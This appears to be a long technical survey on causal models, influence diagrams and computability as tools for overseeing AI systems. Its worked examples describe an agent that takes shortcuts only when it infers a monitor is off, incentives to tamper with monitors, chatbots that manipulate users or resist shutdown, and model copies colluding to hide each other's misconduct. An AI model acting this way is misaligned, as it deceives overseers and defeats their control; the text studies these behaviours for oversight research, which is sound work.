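The theorem shows that a map exists but not that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of different complexity. Their non-linear maps were reversible networks, which repeatedly change one part of the activations by an amount that depends on the rest. The map for the all-at-once network works in much the same way.

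In one task, a small network receives four vectors and decides whether the statements "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" are both true or both false. With non-linear maps, the network matched an algorithm that evaluates the two statements separately almost perfectly in every layer. With linear maps, the match became much worse in the third layer, which on its own might suggest that the network has finished with these intermediate results by then. The most complex maps reached an interchange intervention accuracy of over 80% even on an untrained network with random weights.

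A second task used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Given a text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm determines the order of the names, then picks the right one. Only the two larger models learned the task. Yet for every model size, non-linear maps perfectly matched the algorithm to models with random weights. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

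In the task with four vectors, the search failed for an algorithm that first copies one vector. Its score stayed at about 50% with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear map was too small, because the network seemed to contain the necessary information.

An overseer could make the same mistake with T. Using a flexible map, they might find a variable for "takes this for a test" in a model with random weights, which can't recognise a test. High accuracy alone therefore does not show that a model has such a variable and acts on it.

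### Whether a categorical definition rules out such maps

Lorenz and Tull require the change of coordinates in a distributed abstraction to be deterministic and reversible, to keep the inputs separate from the other variables, and to produce a model with no causal loops. The maps that Sutter and colleagues consider meet these conditions, because they leave the inputs unchanged and rewrite each layer separately, so each layer still depends only on the one before. The definition does not limit how complicated the map may be. The vacuity result therefore applies to distributed abstraction based on interchange interventions.

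The mechanism-level condition seems more promising. Lorenz and Tull state it for constructive abstractions, but we can also apply it to a network after changing its coordinates. In the new coordinates, the all-at-once network has the mechanisms u₁ = x₁ + x₂ and u₂ = 100x₁ + 10x₂ + x₃, and its output is u₁ + (the last digit of u₂). The wiring has a path from x₁ to the output through u₂ that bypasses u₁, the coordinate for S. The condition therefore fails, and mechanism-level abstraction excludes this map.

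But the condition no longer excludes such maps if the network stores the three digits in three separate idle neurons instead of one. We can then subtract the neuron that holds x₃ from h₁, and the rewritten network adds u₁ and x₃ without any route around S. The right-first hypothesis passes in the same way. The condition excluded the first map because one neuron held all the digits, which has nothing to do with whether the network computes S. None of these definitions excludes such maps by itself, so an overseer has to restrict the map in some other way.

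### Restricting the map and testing it on new cases

The most common restriction is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues found that in the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's performance, whereas a complex non-linear map was almost perfectly accurate from the start. This makes linear maps look like the better guide to what the model has learned. The researchers share that intuition but say they can't justify it formally.

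Linear maps have two weaknesses. They miss any concept the network stores non-linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that found such concepts. They can also perform part of the computation that is then credited to the network. For example, subtracting an idle neuron from h₁ is a linear map, yet it yields S in a network that adds all the digits at once. (Sutter and colleagues allow only rotations and reflections, but these also suffice if the idle neurons hold twice the digits.) In their experiments, linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task itself.

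Another reply is to test the map on cases unlike those used to train it. In the Pythia test, the non-linear map's accuracy was low when the names differed from those in training. It had apparently learned facts about particular names rather than a general way to read their order. An overseer could train a map for T on coding scenarios and test it on medical ones. Such a test catches maps that memorise, but the map for the all-at-once network would pass, because its formula works for every input.

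Overseers can also use controls. Researchers faced a similar problem with probes, which are small classifiers that read a concept from activations. A powerful probe can learn the concept by itself, so one remedy was to check how well the probe could learn arbitrary labels. An overseer might likewise search for T in a copy of the network with random weights, or try to align the network with a rival causal model. If these controls do just as well, the original result is not evidence for T.

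### Preferring short explanations

We could instead allow any map but count its complexity against the explanation. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) develops a general theory of this kind. It builds on a 2024 definition by Sean Tull and colleagues, which applies to any model with a diagram of its parts and a functor that assigns each part its actual computation.

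An interpretation in this sense consists of two maps into a set of terms that people can understand. The first, I_S, gives each part of the diagram an explanation. The second, I_C, explains a computation on the basis of what it does. The two must agree:

I_S = I_C ∘ ·

where · is the functor from the diagram to the computations. An overseer may not label a box "adds the first two digits" if the function inside it adds all three. Two boxes that perform the same computation must also get the same explanation, wherever they are in the network.

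This condition alone allows trivial explanations, such as labelling every box "a mathematical function". Gauderis and colleagues therefore require each component's explanation to be faithful, meaning that one can rebuild the component's computation from it to within a chosen margin of error. Predicting the whole model's output isn't enough, because a wrong account of its parts can also do that.

The overseer chooses how to measure the error, for instance only on typical inputs or also under interventions. If the rebuilt parts are exact, the whole is exact too, but small errors can grow when the parts are joined. An error of 0.1 in one component becomes an error of 5 if the next component multiplies its input by 50, so the overseer still has to check the rebuilt model as a whole.

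Among the explanations that are faithful enough, Gauderis and colleagues prefer the shortest. They use the principle of minimum description length, which comes from information theory. The cost of describing a model is the length of its explanation plus the length of the corrections needed to recover the model's exact behaviour:

L(D) = L(I_S(D)) + L(D | I_S(D))

Here D is the diagram and L is a length in bits. Since the overseer knows the network exactly, the second term doesn't have to allow for noisy data. Gauderis and colleagues set a limit on this term and then minimize the first.

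Gauderis and colleagues propose compressive refinement, which reorganises a model into simpler parts while preserving what it computes, because the original layers and neurons may not be the best parts to explain. In their illustration, a model identifies animals and their colours. The mechanisms for the two tasks look entangled in the original diagram, but the refined diagram separates them, and each then has a much simpler explanation. The paper also derives a condition under which a shorter diagram guarantees a shorter explanation. This is useful because a computer can measure the diagram's length without asking people how hard they find the explanation.

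For the all-at-once network, this approach favours the right answer, because "add the three digits" is shorter than "add the first two, store all three as one number, extract the last digit and add it". But which explanation is shorter depends on the language used. If the language only has a word for adding two numbers, any explanation must add two of the digits first, and nothing in the network determines which two. Similarly, an explanation in terms of tests and suspicion is short only in a language that has words for them.

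Gauderis and colleagues present their theory as a blueprint for automating the search for explanations. The Pythia experiments by Sutter and colleagues offer some support for the role of simplicity, although they measured the complexity of alignment maps, not the length of explanations. As the largest model learned the task, simpler maps were enough, until non-linear maps with only one or two layers matched the algorithm perfectly. An overseer looking for T could therefore report the simplest map that works for the trained model and the simplest that works for the same network with random weights.

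## Questions about an agent's decisions and incentives

An overseer may want to know how an agent would choose if its reward, its information or its chance of being shut down were different. A do-intervention replaces one mechanism and leaves the others as they were, including the agent's way of choosing. But if developers retrain the agent after the change, its way of choosing changes too. For example, training with Google's misplaced penalty changed how often the model mentioned its shortcuts.

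### Three answers to one question

Suppose an agent can do a task honestly or take a shortcut, and a monitor sometimes blocks runs with shortcuts. The numbers are invented.

| Variable | What the value 1 means | Probability of the value 1 |
|---|---|---|
| W | The monitor is running | 0.8 |
| L | A certain line appears in the agent's log | 1 if W=1; 0.5 if W=0 |
| D | The agent takes a shortcut | Depends on the agent's policy |
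| B | The monitor blocks the run | 0.9 if W=1 and D=1; otherwise 0 |

The agent's reward U is 10 for a shortcut, 6 for honest work and 0 for a blocked run. It sees L but not W. If the line appears, the monitor is running with probability 0.8/0.9, so it would block a shortcut with probability 0.8. A shortcut then earns 2 on average, less than the 6 for honest work. If the line is missing, the monitor must be off and a shortcut earns 10. The best policy is therefore to take a shortcut only when the line is missing, which happens in 10% of runs.

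The overseer now asks how often the agent would take shortcuts without the monitor. This question has at least three readings.

| Reading | What changes | Runs with a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| The policy is fixed and the agent sees nothing new | The monitor keeps running but can no longer block anything | 10% |
| The policy responds to what it observes | The monitor is off, so the line appears in only half of the runs | 50% |
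| Developers retrain the policy | The monitor is off during training too, so shortcuts always pay | 100% |

The 10% and 50% figures come from do-interventions on B and W, with the same box for D. The 100% figure requires a new box for D. An overseer who briefly switched the monitor off would measure 50%, and could badly underestimate the figure for a model trained without the monitor.

Telling a language model in its prompt that the monitor is off gives it a new observation. Its weights stay the same, so we only need to add a wire for the message. But a capable model may infer from the message that shortcuts are now advantageous, and then behave much like the retrained model.

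### Influence diagrams and mechanism variables

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with three kinds of node. Chance nodes are ordinary variables, decision nodes are the agent's choices, and utility nodes are what the agent tries to maximise. In the example, W, L and B are chance nodes, D is a decision node and U is a utility node. An arrow into a decision node means that the agent observes the variable at its tail. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) add exogenous noise for every variable and a function for every variable except the decision. Choosing a policy supplies the missing function and makes the model an ordinary SCM.

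The diagram so far doesn't show how the policy depends on the rest of the model. To show this, *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) gives each variable an extra parent, called a mechanism variable, whose value is the original variable's entire mechanism. Θ_W, the mechanism variable of W, sets how often the monitor runs. Π_D, the mechanism variable of D, is the agent's decision rule. An arrow from Θ_W to Π_D means that the agent's rule depends on how often the monitor runs.

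We can now express retraining as an intervention. Setting W to 0 and setting Θ_W to "never runs" both switch the monitor off. The first leaves Π_D unchanged, which gives 50%, while the second changes Π_D through the new arrow, which gives 100%. Hammond and colleagues call the first a post-policy intervention, because it comes after the agent settles on a policy, and the second a pre-policy intervention, because it comes before.

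For a single agent, a string diagram can represent this without new theory. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) defines a graph with mechanism variables as a special kind of causal Bayesian network. In the example, the agent has four possible deterministic rules, since it can take the shortcut or not for each of L's two values. One wire carries the rule. A training box produces the rule from Θ_W and the other settings, and another box applies it to L to produce D.

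The overseer still has to supply the contents of the training box. The example assumes that training finds the best policy, which real training may not do. Under Google's penalty, the best policy would presumably have been never to mention a shortcut. The model did mention shortcuts less often, as the assumption predicts, but it still mentioned most of them at the end of training.

With several agents, each agent's rule can depend on the others' rules. Hammond and colleagues use a game in which a worker, who is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university. A firm then decides whether to hire the worker, seeing only whether the worker went. A job is worth 5 to the worker, and going to university lowers the payoff by 1 for a hard-working worker and by 2 for a lazy one. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard-working worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses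 1 by rejecting a hard-working one.

Suppose a lottery sends half of all workers to university. If the firm knows about the lottery, a degree gives it no information about the worker, so its best policy is to hire everyone. The worker's average payoff is then 5 − 0.75 = 4.25. If the firm doesn't know, it keeps its old policy. But the original game has several Nash equilibria, which are sets of policies in which nobody gains by changing only their own. The worker's payoff can be anything from 1.75 to 4.25, depending on which equilibrium the worker and firm were in, so Hammond and colleagues define the answer to such a query as a set.

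Some agents may know about an intervention while others don't. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) allows for this by building every intervention from four basic operations: fixing a variable, fixing a mechanism, adding a variable and removing one. An overseer could use these operations to ask what would happen if developers retrained one of two cooperating agents for a new monitor and left the other as it was.

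### When an agent has a reason to control something

We can use influence diagrams to ask what an agent would gain by influencing a variable X. Let X_d be the value that X would have if the agent chose d. Let U_{X_d} be the utility if X took that value while the agent's actual choice affected everything else as usual. Everitt and colleagues say that there is an instrumental control incentive on X if, given what the agent observes, o,

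E[U_{X_d} | o] ≠ E[U | o]

for some decision d, under every optimal policy. This is a counterfactual with two worlds. We find X in a world where the agent chose d, and use that value in the world where it follows its policy.

The variable B records whether the monitor blocks the run. When the log line appears, the optimal policy is honest work, which earns 6. If the monitor blocked these honest runs as often as it would block shortcuts, the agent would earn only 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. Because the two values differ, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on B, meaning that it works honestly partly to avoid a block.

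Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through X to the utility. No such chain passes through W, so the agent has no incentive to control whether the monitor is running, whatever the probabilities and utilities are. But if the agent had permission to change the monitor's settings, we would need to add a variable for whether the monitor is still running after the agent acts. A chain would then run from D through this variable to B and U, and the agent could have an incentive to tamper with the monitor.

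If the graph is right, a missing chain rules out the incentive. A chain shows only that some model with this graph has the incentive, and the test doesn't measure how strong the incentive is.

Developers can also use the test to redesign a system. Everitt and colleagues consider a recommender that earns reward for clicks and can increase them by changing its users' opinions. They propose rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the users' original opinions. Changing opinions then can't affect the reward. This works only if the separate model predicts what users would click with their original opinions, and hasn't learned the effects of earlier manipulation.

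### Shutdown games

An agent's own shutdown may be the variable that matters most to an overseer. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) studies shutdown with influence diagrams called shutdown games, based on *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023). The agent first takes an action that may influence the human. The human then asks it to shut down (H=0) or lets it continue (H=1). The agent decides how to respond, and either shuts down (S=0) or doesn't. U is now the human's utility, where zero is neutral. Carey and Everitt's example is a chatbot that developers trained to keep people talking for as long as possible.

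They state three conditions, in which o is what the human observes:

| Condition | Definition | How a chatbot could violate it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is obedient | P(S=0 \| do(H=0)) = 1 | It opens a new window when the user closes the old one |
| The human is vigilant | H=0 whenever E[U \| o] < E[U_{S=0} \| o] | It talks the user out of leaving |
| The agent is cautious | E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0 | It makes itself so necessary that switching it off does harm |

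If all three hold, the human's expected utility is at least zero. For any observation o, if continuing would be worse than shutting down, the vigilant human asks for shutdown and the obedient agent complies. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good. So E[U | o] is never below E[U_{S=0} | o], and averaging over all observations gives E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}]. Caution makes the right-hand side at least zero.

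Obedience has to be defined by a do-intervention, because logs can be misleading. A chatbot that persuades every user not to ask for shutdown never ignores a request, so its record is perfect. Under the do-intervention, a request is made anyway, and obedience depends on what the chatbot would then do.

A good outcome for the user doesn't prove that the user is in control, either. Suppose half of users gain 1 from continuing, half lose 1, and shutdown gives 0. An obedient chatbot with vigilant users produces an average of ½. A chatbot that manipulates its users into asking for the opposite of what is good for them, and then does the opposite of what they ask, also produces an average of ½. But Carey and Everitt calculate that if the users came to care only about being obeyed, this second chatbot would give them −1, which is worse than shutdown.

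The guarantee concerns an average, so some runs can still do harm. It also applies to only one policy, so an overseer who retrains the agent has to check the conditions again. The most serious problem is that vigilance and caution both depend on the human's true utility. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that if developers could write this utility down, they could train the agent to maximise it, and shutdown would matter much less.

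One method they analyse, causal indifference, needs no such knowledge. The agent maximises

E[R_N | do(H=1)] + E[R_S | do(H=0)],

where R_N rewards its normal task and R_S rewards shutting down. In effect, it plans with a diagram from which someone has cut the box for H, so it gains nothing by influencing the request. It does gain by being ready to obey. However, it has no incentive to keep the human properly informed, so vigilance can still fail.

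### Observing one's act and intervening on it

An agent's choice can also be evidence about something that happened earlier, such as an overseer's prediction of that choice. Philosophers study this with Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing 1 unit of money. A reliable predictor has already put 1,000 units in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty.

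In *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories*, Di Lavore and Román (2023) draw a string diagram of a decision problem in which an agent's act is predicted. They use a cd-category with conditionals and comparators, which lets them impose constraints on a process. The diagram has one box for the agent's act and another for the prediction. A comparator requires the two to match, and a third box turns them into a payoff. To evaluate an act, they attach the effect for that act to the agent's wire, normalise the result and calculate the average payoff. Evidential decision theory recommends the act with the highest average payoff.

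If the predictor is always right, observing that the agent takes one box gives an expected payoff of 1,000, and observing that it takes both gives 1. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, as in MacDermott and colleagues' version, the expected payoffs are 0.99 × 1,000 = 990 for taking one box and 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,001 = 11 for taking both. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends taking one box.

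Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects, so we might try replacing the agent's box with a fixed act. In Di Lavore and Román's diagram, the comparator encodes that the act and the prediction agree, but not why they agree. It still forces the prediction to match the new act, so normalising gives the same payoffs as before.

For an intervention to give a different answer, the diagram must include the cause of the agreement. MacDermott and colleagues use the agent's decision rule, which determines the act and which the predictor has studied. Suppose half of all agents have a rule to take one box. There are then three calculations:

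| Calculation | Take one box | Take both |
|---|---|---|
| Observe the act | 990 | 11 |
| Intervene on the act | 500 | 501 |
| Intervene on the decision rule | 990 | 11 |

Intervening on the act cuts its link to the rule, so the opaque box is full half of the time whatever the agent does. Taking both boxes then always adds 1, which is why causal decision theory recommends it. Intervening on the rule changes both the prediction and the act. MacDermott and colleagues use this second intervention to represent functional decision theory. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes the theory as treating one's decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function.

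The calculations also need different data. An agent could use records of similar agents to estimate the payoffs for observing an act. To estimate the payoffs for intervening on an act, someone would have to assign acts at random in a way the predictor couldn't foresee.

Observing the act and intervening on the rule can give different recommendations when the agent sees more. In a variant where both boxes are transparent, MacDermott and colleagues conclude that evidential decision theory now recommends taking both, since an agent that sees a full box gets 1,001 instead of 1,000. Di Lavore and Román conclude that it still recommends taking one, probably because their general rule attaches an effect to the act but not to what the agent sees. MacDermott and colleagues condition on both, which seems closer to the usual meaning of evidential decision theory. The disagreement is easy to locate in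 the diagrams, because one version has an extra effect on the wire that carries the agent's observation.

These differences could matter when one AI system oversees another. Some safety proposals have several agents monitor each other, on the assumption that each will report the others' misconduct. MacDermott and colleagues warn that agents that reason in certain ways might instead cooperate against their overseers. If two copies of a model monitor each other, a string diagram shows their shared decision rule as one wire that splits to feed both copies. Fixing one copy's act leaves the other's unchanged, but changing the shared rule can change both. A copy that reasons about the rule may therefore stay silent about the other's misconduct, expecting the other to do the same.

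Evidential reasoning can also go wrong. Di Lavore and Román model an imaginary world in which a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless and slightly pleasant. Evidential decision theory recommends against smoking because smoking is evidence of the gene. The gene is a confounder, like the artificial-looking scenarios in the test example. Di Lavore and Román leave a full comparison with causal decision theory to later work, and suggest expressing that theory's interventions in freely generated Markov or partial Markov categories.

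### What is missing from the categorical account

There appears to be no full categorical account of causal influence diagrams or causal games. The closest work is on open games, which Ghani, Hedges and colleagues introduced in *Compositional Game Theory* (2016) to build large economic models from smaller ones. An open game is a game with wires to an unspecified environment. Players move in turn when open games are joined in sequence, and at the same time when the games are placed in parallel. Ghani and colleagues show that a variety of ordinary games can be translated into open games with the same Nash equilibria. *Bayesian open games* (2019) extends the approach to random processes and to games in which players have private information.

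Causal games may be translatable into open games in two steps. Hammond and colleagues note in their introduction to causal models that any causal game can be turned into an extensive-form game, which is a tree of possible moves. *Translating Extensive Form Games to Open Games with Agency* (2021) covers the second step. But the tree hides some of the independencies visible in the causal graph. It also doesn't distinguish changes agents can adapt to from changes they can't, the distinction an overseer needs.

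String diagrams can already represent part of an influence diagram. Before anyone chooses a policy, the diagram has a gap where the decision box belongs, like the comb in the smoking example. The diagram outputs the agent's observation, takes in a decision and then outputs a utility. Filling the gap with any policy that fits produces an ordinary causal model.

Choosing the best policy is harder to represent. The axioms of a Markov category give rules for joining processes, but not for ranking them by average utility. There may also be several best policies, whereas a channel gives one distribution for each input. With two or more agents, each agent's policy can depend on the others' policies, which creates loops that the string diagrams of causal models don't allow. An overseer can avoid these problems by calculating the policies separately and adding them to the diagram as fixed boxes, but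 must then recalculate them after every change that the agents could learn about or train on.

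## Computability and the cost of an answer

We can recalculate an answer after every change only if a program can find it in a reasonable time. An answer may exist that no program can compute, or computing it may take too long even when we know the model completely. We may know only a few facts about the system and have to consider every model that fits them. We may also need a sequence of diagram rewrites that nobody has found yet.

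### A conditional that no program can compute

A distribution over continuous values is computable if a program can sample from it to any precision we want. *An Application of Computable Distributions to the Semantics of Probabilistic Programs* (Huang, Morrisett and Spitters, 2018) describes a program that samples from the uniform distribution by using coin flips to halve an interval repeatedly. *On the Computability of Conditional Probability* (Ackerman, Freer and Roy, 2010) constructs a computable joint distribution whose conditional distribution no program can compute.

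The construction relies on the fact that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program eventually stops (the halting problem). We number all programs 0, 1, 2 and so on.

1. Pick a program N at random. Program 0 has probability 4/5, program 1 has 4/25, and each later program is five times less likely than the one before.
2. Run program N, and after each step generate one binary digit of a number X between 0 and 1.
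3. While the program is running, choose each digit by a fair coin flip.
4. If the program stops, choose the digit for that step by a biased flip that gives 0 with probability 2/3. Choose all later digits by fair flips.

Sampling X is easy because each digit requires only a limited number of steps. But suppose we learn the exact value x of X and want to know the probability that N was 0. Bayes' rule requires the total density of X at x:

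D(x) = Σ_n P(N=n) × p(x | n)

If program n never stops, p(x | n) is 1. If it stops, p(x | n) is 4/3 or 2/3, depending on whether x has a 0 or a 1 at the digit for that step. If we multiply D(x) by 15/4 and write the result in base five, the digit for program n is 3 if the program runs forever, and 4 or 2 if it stops. For example, a result beginning 3.42 would mean that program 0 runs forever and programs 1 and 2 stop. A program that computed the conditional would give us D(x) and so solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Ackerman and colleagues prove that no program can compute the conditional even on a set of values of X with total probability just above 5/6.

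They also construct a version in which the conditional changes smoothly with x but is still uncomputable. The difficulty is that no approximation to a joint distribution, however good, constrains the conditional at a single point. We could move a millionth of the total probability to exactly x and choose any conditional there, and the joint distribution would hardly change.

Computability limits what we can do with a Markov category in practice. If we keep only the channels between standard Borel spaces that a program can run, we can still compose channels and copy and discard values, but some joint distributions no longer have conditionals.

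Ackerman and colleagues also give conditions under which a program can compute the conditional:

- The observation takes separate values, such as "flag" and "no flag", each with positive probability.
- The observation has a bounded, computable density given the unknown quantity, so that Bayes' rule applies.
- The observation is a measurement with independent noise, and the noise has a bounded, computable density.

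The third condition makes the answer computable even when the conditional on the noiseless quantity is uncomputable. The answer approaches the noiseless one as the noise shrinks, but no general method can determine how little noise is enough for a given accuracy.

An overseer's records are mostly of the first kind, because text comes in tokens and a computer stores activations with a limited number of digits. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out answering any particular question about a logged run. It shows that no general tool can handle every probabilistic program and every observation, although Huang and colleagues note that the problem cases don't come up in practice.

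When the variables take discrete values, we can compute a conditional by rejection sampling, which means running the probabilistic model repeatedly and keeping only the runs that match the evidence. If the evidence has probability p, we need 1/p runs on average for each one we keep. In the test example, the evidence is that the AI suspects a test and behaves well. This happens in 43.5% of runs, so we need about 2.3 runs for each one we keep. If the evidence had a probability of one in a million, we would need a million runs on average.

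### From one world to two

Suppose we have a complete SCM whose variables all take finitely many values. We can then compute the answer to every query by adding up probabilities over all combinations of noise values. But 300 yes-or-no noise variables have about 10⁹⁰ combinations.

A better method is to eliminate one variable at a time. For each variable, we multiply all the tables that include it, sum over its values, and keep the result as a new table over its neighbours. The time and memory needed depend mainly on the size of the largest table. The width of an elimination order is the number of variables in that table minus one, and the treewidth w of the graph is the smallest width that any order achieves. With the best order and yes-or-no variables, the largest table has 2^(w+1) entries.

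Han and colleagues prove that if a graph has treewidth w, its twin network has treewidth at most 2w + 1. The bound holds because we can follow a good elimination order for the original graph and eliminate both copies of each variable together. Each new table then contains at most two copies of every variable in the corresponding old table. A table with w + 1 variables becomes one with at most 2(w + 1), so the number of entries is at most squared.

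In the test example, the function for Y connects Y, K, T and the noise for Y. These four variables must share a table, and no table needs to be larger, so w is 3. The bound for the twin network is 7, which allows a table of eight variables, with 256 entries if each variable takes two values. With a good order, the largest table has at most six variables and 64 entries.

These counts tend to be too low because noise often needs more than two values. A yes-or-no variable can depend on two yes-or-no causes in 16 ways, so the noise for Y may need 16 values, one for each. With ten causes, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways. A sparse graph therefore keeps the amount of computation low only if the noise also takes few values.

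Han and colleagues conclude that counterfactual reasoning is tractable whenever ordinary reasoning on the same SCM is. This is right in theory, but squaring the number of table entries can still make a calculation impossible on a given computer. At a treewidth of 20, the largest table has about two million entries and takes up 17 megabytes at eight bytes per entry. A table with the square of that number of entries takes up 35 terabytes.

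They also measured the gap on random SCMs, with 50 networks for each size:

| Random SCM | Average width, one world | Average width, two worlds | 2w + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 variables, at most 3 causes each | 7.5 | 14.0 | 16 |
| 300 variables, at most 5 causes each | 82.5 | 124.3 | 166 |

The counts leave out the noise variables added to each network. The figure of 124.3 comes from a method that removes variables from some tables because they are functions of their causes. The method works even if we don't know the functions. All the widths come from quick search methods, so better orders may exist.

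Answering the counterfactual takes less computation than the bound allows, but this hardly matters in the larger networks. A width of 82.5 already means a table with about 10²⁵ entries, so exact inference is infeasible even for a single world.

For N worlds, the bound becomes N(w + 1) − 1, which raises the table size to the power N. With a treewidth of 10, one world needs about 2,000 entries and three worlds may need 8.6 billion. It is therefore worth shrinking the diagram with simplify-cf before calculating. The same bound covers worlds that share only some of their noise. Han and colleagues use it for a circuit whose faults persist while its inputs change, and it would also apply to replays that keep the scenario but draw fresh randomness for the sampler.

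### Checking every model that fits the facts

Overseers rarely have a complete SCM. More often, they know a few rates and want to work out what those rates imply. For instance, the rates of 15% and 60% for artificial-looking scenarios imply a probability of at most 71% that a clean, suspicious run would have gone wrong without suspicion.

In general, finding out what the facts imply is a satisfiability problem. We have to decide whether any SCM makes a given list of statements about probabilities all true. If no SCM satisfies both the known facts and the negation of a claim, the facts imply the claim.

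Dörfler, van der Zander and colleagues (2024), in *From Probability to Counterfactuals*, work out how hard this is for different kinds of statement. The entries below are complexity classes, and each problem is among the hardest in its class:

| Operations allowed on probabilities | Seeing | Doing | Imagining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | NP | NP | NP |
| Addition and summation signs | NP^PP | PSPACE | NEXP |
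| Addition and multiplication | ∃R | ∃R | ∃R |
| Addition, multiplication and summation signs | succ-∃R | succ-∃R | succ-∃R |

A summation sign discards a variable by adding up a probability over all the variable's values. It also makes statements much shorter, since ten nested signs over yes-or-no variables stand for 1,024 terms. Complexity theorists measure the resources a problem requires relative to the length of its input, so shortening the input can make the problem harder.

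A program can quickly check a proposed solution to a problem in NP. For problems in NP^PP, the check also involves counting the solutions of a logical formula. PSPACE problems need only a moderate amount of memory but possibly a very long time. For problems in NEXP, even the proposed solution may be exponentially long. Researchers believe that NP^PP, PSPACE and NEXP are each harder than the one before, though nobody has proved every step.

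The cost rises across the second row because each kind of statement can express more than the one before. With summation signs, a statement about seeing can express how many combinations of values satisfy a logical formula. A statement about doing can also express "for every value of this variable, there is a value of that one", because we can set one variable by intervention and let another respond. A program can save memory by checking these interventions one at a time and discarding each before the next. A counterfactual statement can compare the results of several interventions, so the program has to keep the whole model, including function tables that can be exponentially long.

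Multiplication closes this gap by making the lowest level as hard as the highest. A joint distribution of n yes-or-no variables has 2ⁿ probabilities, and a short formula with products and summation signs can impose polynomial equations on all of them. Such problems form the class succ-∃R, the compressed version of ∃R, which covers ordinary systems of polynomial equations and inequalities. Van der Zander, Bläser and Liśkiewicz proved in *The Hardness of Reasoning about Probabilities and Causality* (2023) that questions about seeing and doing are already this hard. Dörfler and colleagues add that we can expand all the sums in a counterfactual problem and solve the resulting, exponentially longer system in the same way. Counterfactual statements can still express more than statements about seeing and doing, but in the worst case they are no harder to check.

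Multiplication is hard to avoid, because statements about independence involve products. Van der Zander and colleagues use products to encode a graph with the same shape as the one for smoking, tar and cancer. One equation requires the joint distribution to be the product of the graph's channels, and others fix the directions of the arrows. The formula for the effect of smoking is correct if it follows from these equations. The hardness results apply to the language as a whole, and many useful questions in it are much easier. For example, Shpitser and Pearl's algorithm finds formulas like the one for smoking in polynomial time.

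*Gateways to Tractability for Satisfiability in Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (Ganian, Gründel and Wietheger, 2025) identifies some easier cases. For statements about seeing that use only addition, an algorithm is efficient if each variable has few values and the statements have low treewidth. Treewidth is measured here on a graph that joins two variables if they appear in the same probability, which can differ from the causal graph. The algorithm solves a linear program, a system of linear equations and inequalities, with one unknown for each combination of values in each small group of variables. For 100 yes-or-no variables and a treewidth of 3, there are a few thousand unknowns instead of 2¹⁰⁰.

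Low treewidth is not enough for interventions or counterfactuals. Ganian and colleagues have an efficient method for these only when the total number of variables and the number of values are both small. They use a single hidden variable that selects the functions for all the observed variables at once. Four yes-or-no variables in a known order have 32,768 combinations of functions, and five have about two billion, so the number of variables must be very small. The missing arrows in the test example reduce its count to 512. A linear program of that size is easy to solve, but its constraints can't require the noise of different variables to be independent, so its solutions may include models that the causal graph rules out.

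Both methods fail when the facts include products, which make the problem ∃R-hard even for a single variable with many values. They also fail if the facts can contain "or". The problem is then NP-complete even when every statement concerns just one yes-or-no variable. Both methods still work with summation signs if there is a fixed limit on how deeply they are nested.

### Finding the right rewrite

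Even for an easy query, we have to find the steps that turn its diagram into one we can evaluate. Checking whether two diagrams have the same wiring is straightforward. We first erase every box whose outputs are all discarded. Then we trace both diagrams back from their outputs in parallel and compare the boxes we meet. Only one wire feeds each input, so we never have to guess which box comes next.

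Finding places where a rule applies is also fairly easy. If all the boxes in the rule's pattern lie upstream of one final box, a program can try each box of the diagram as that final box and trace the wires back. The hard part is choosing which rules to apply and in what order.

No program can decide, for every set of rules, whether two string diagrams are equal. This is true even for diagrams with a single wire and boxes labelled a, b and so on. Each of these diagrams is a word, and each rule replaces one string of letters with another. In 1947, Emil Post and Andrey Markov independently proved that no program can always decide whether such rules turn one word into another.

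Procedures for specific tasks avoid this difficulty by limiting the rules. The simplify-cf procedure only removes or merges functions, so it always finishes. With N worlds, each variable has at most N copies, and so at most N(N − 1)/2 pairs to compare. The drug example has six variables and three worlds, so 18 comparisons are enough. The derivation for smoking and cancer is harder to automate because it first enlarges the diagram by adding a detour through smoking, a step that a program limited to simplifying would never take.

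Quantomatic, a proof assistant, applies rewriting rules to string diagrams, and DisCoPy, a Python library, builds diagrams and evaluates them with functors. But Jacobs and colleagues still did their derivations by hand in 2025, and the R package cfid works from the causal graph, not from string diagrams.

### The cost for a language model

These problems differ greatly in size when the system is a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. Suppose a transformer has 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, and passes 4,096 activations per token from each layer to the next. Each layer has 32 attention heads, which carry information between tokens.

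A forward pass, one run of the network over a text, takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. For a network with 8 billion parameters and a text of 1,000 tokens, that is 1.6 × 10¹³ operations, or 0.16 seconds on hardware that performs 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. Changing an activation and rerunning the network takes at most one more pass. An interchange intervention needs another pass to read the source's activations, unless we saved them.

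Estimating a rate is also feasible. With 1,000 runs, we can measure a misbehaviour rate of 40% to within about three percentage points. If each run has 10,000 tokens, this takes 27 minutes at the same speed, though generating new text is slower in practice because the model produces tokens one at a time.

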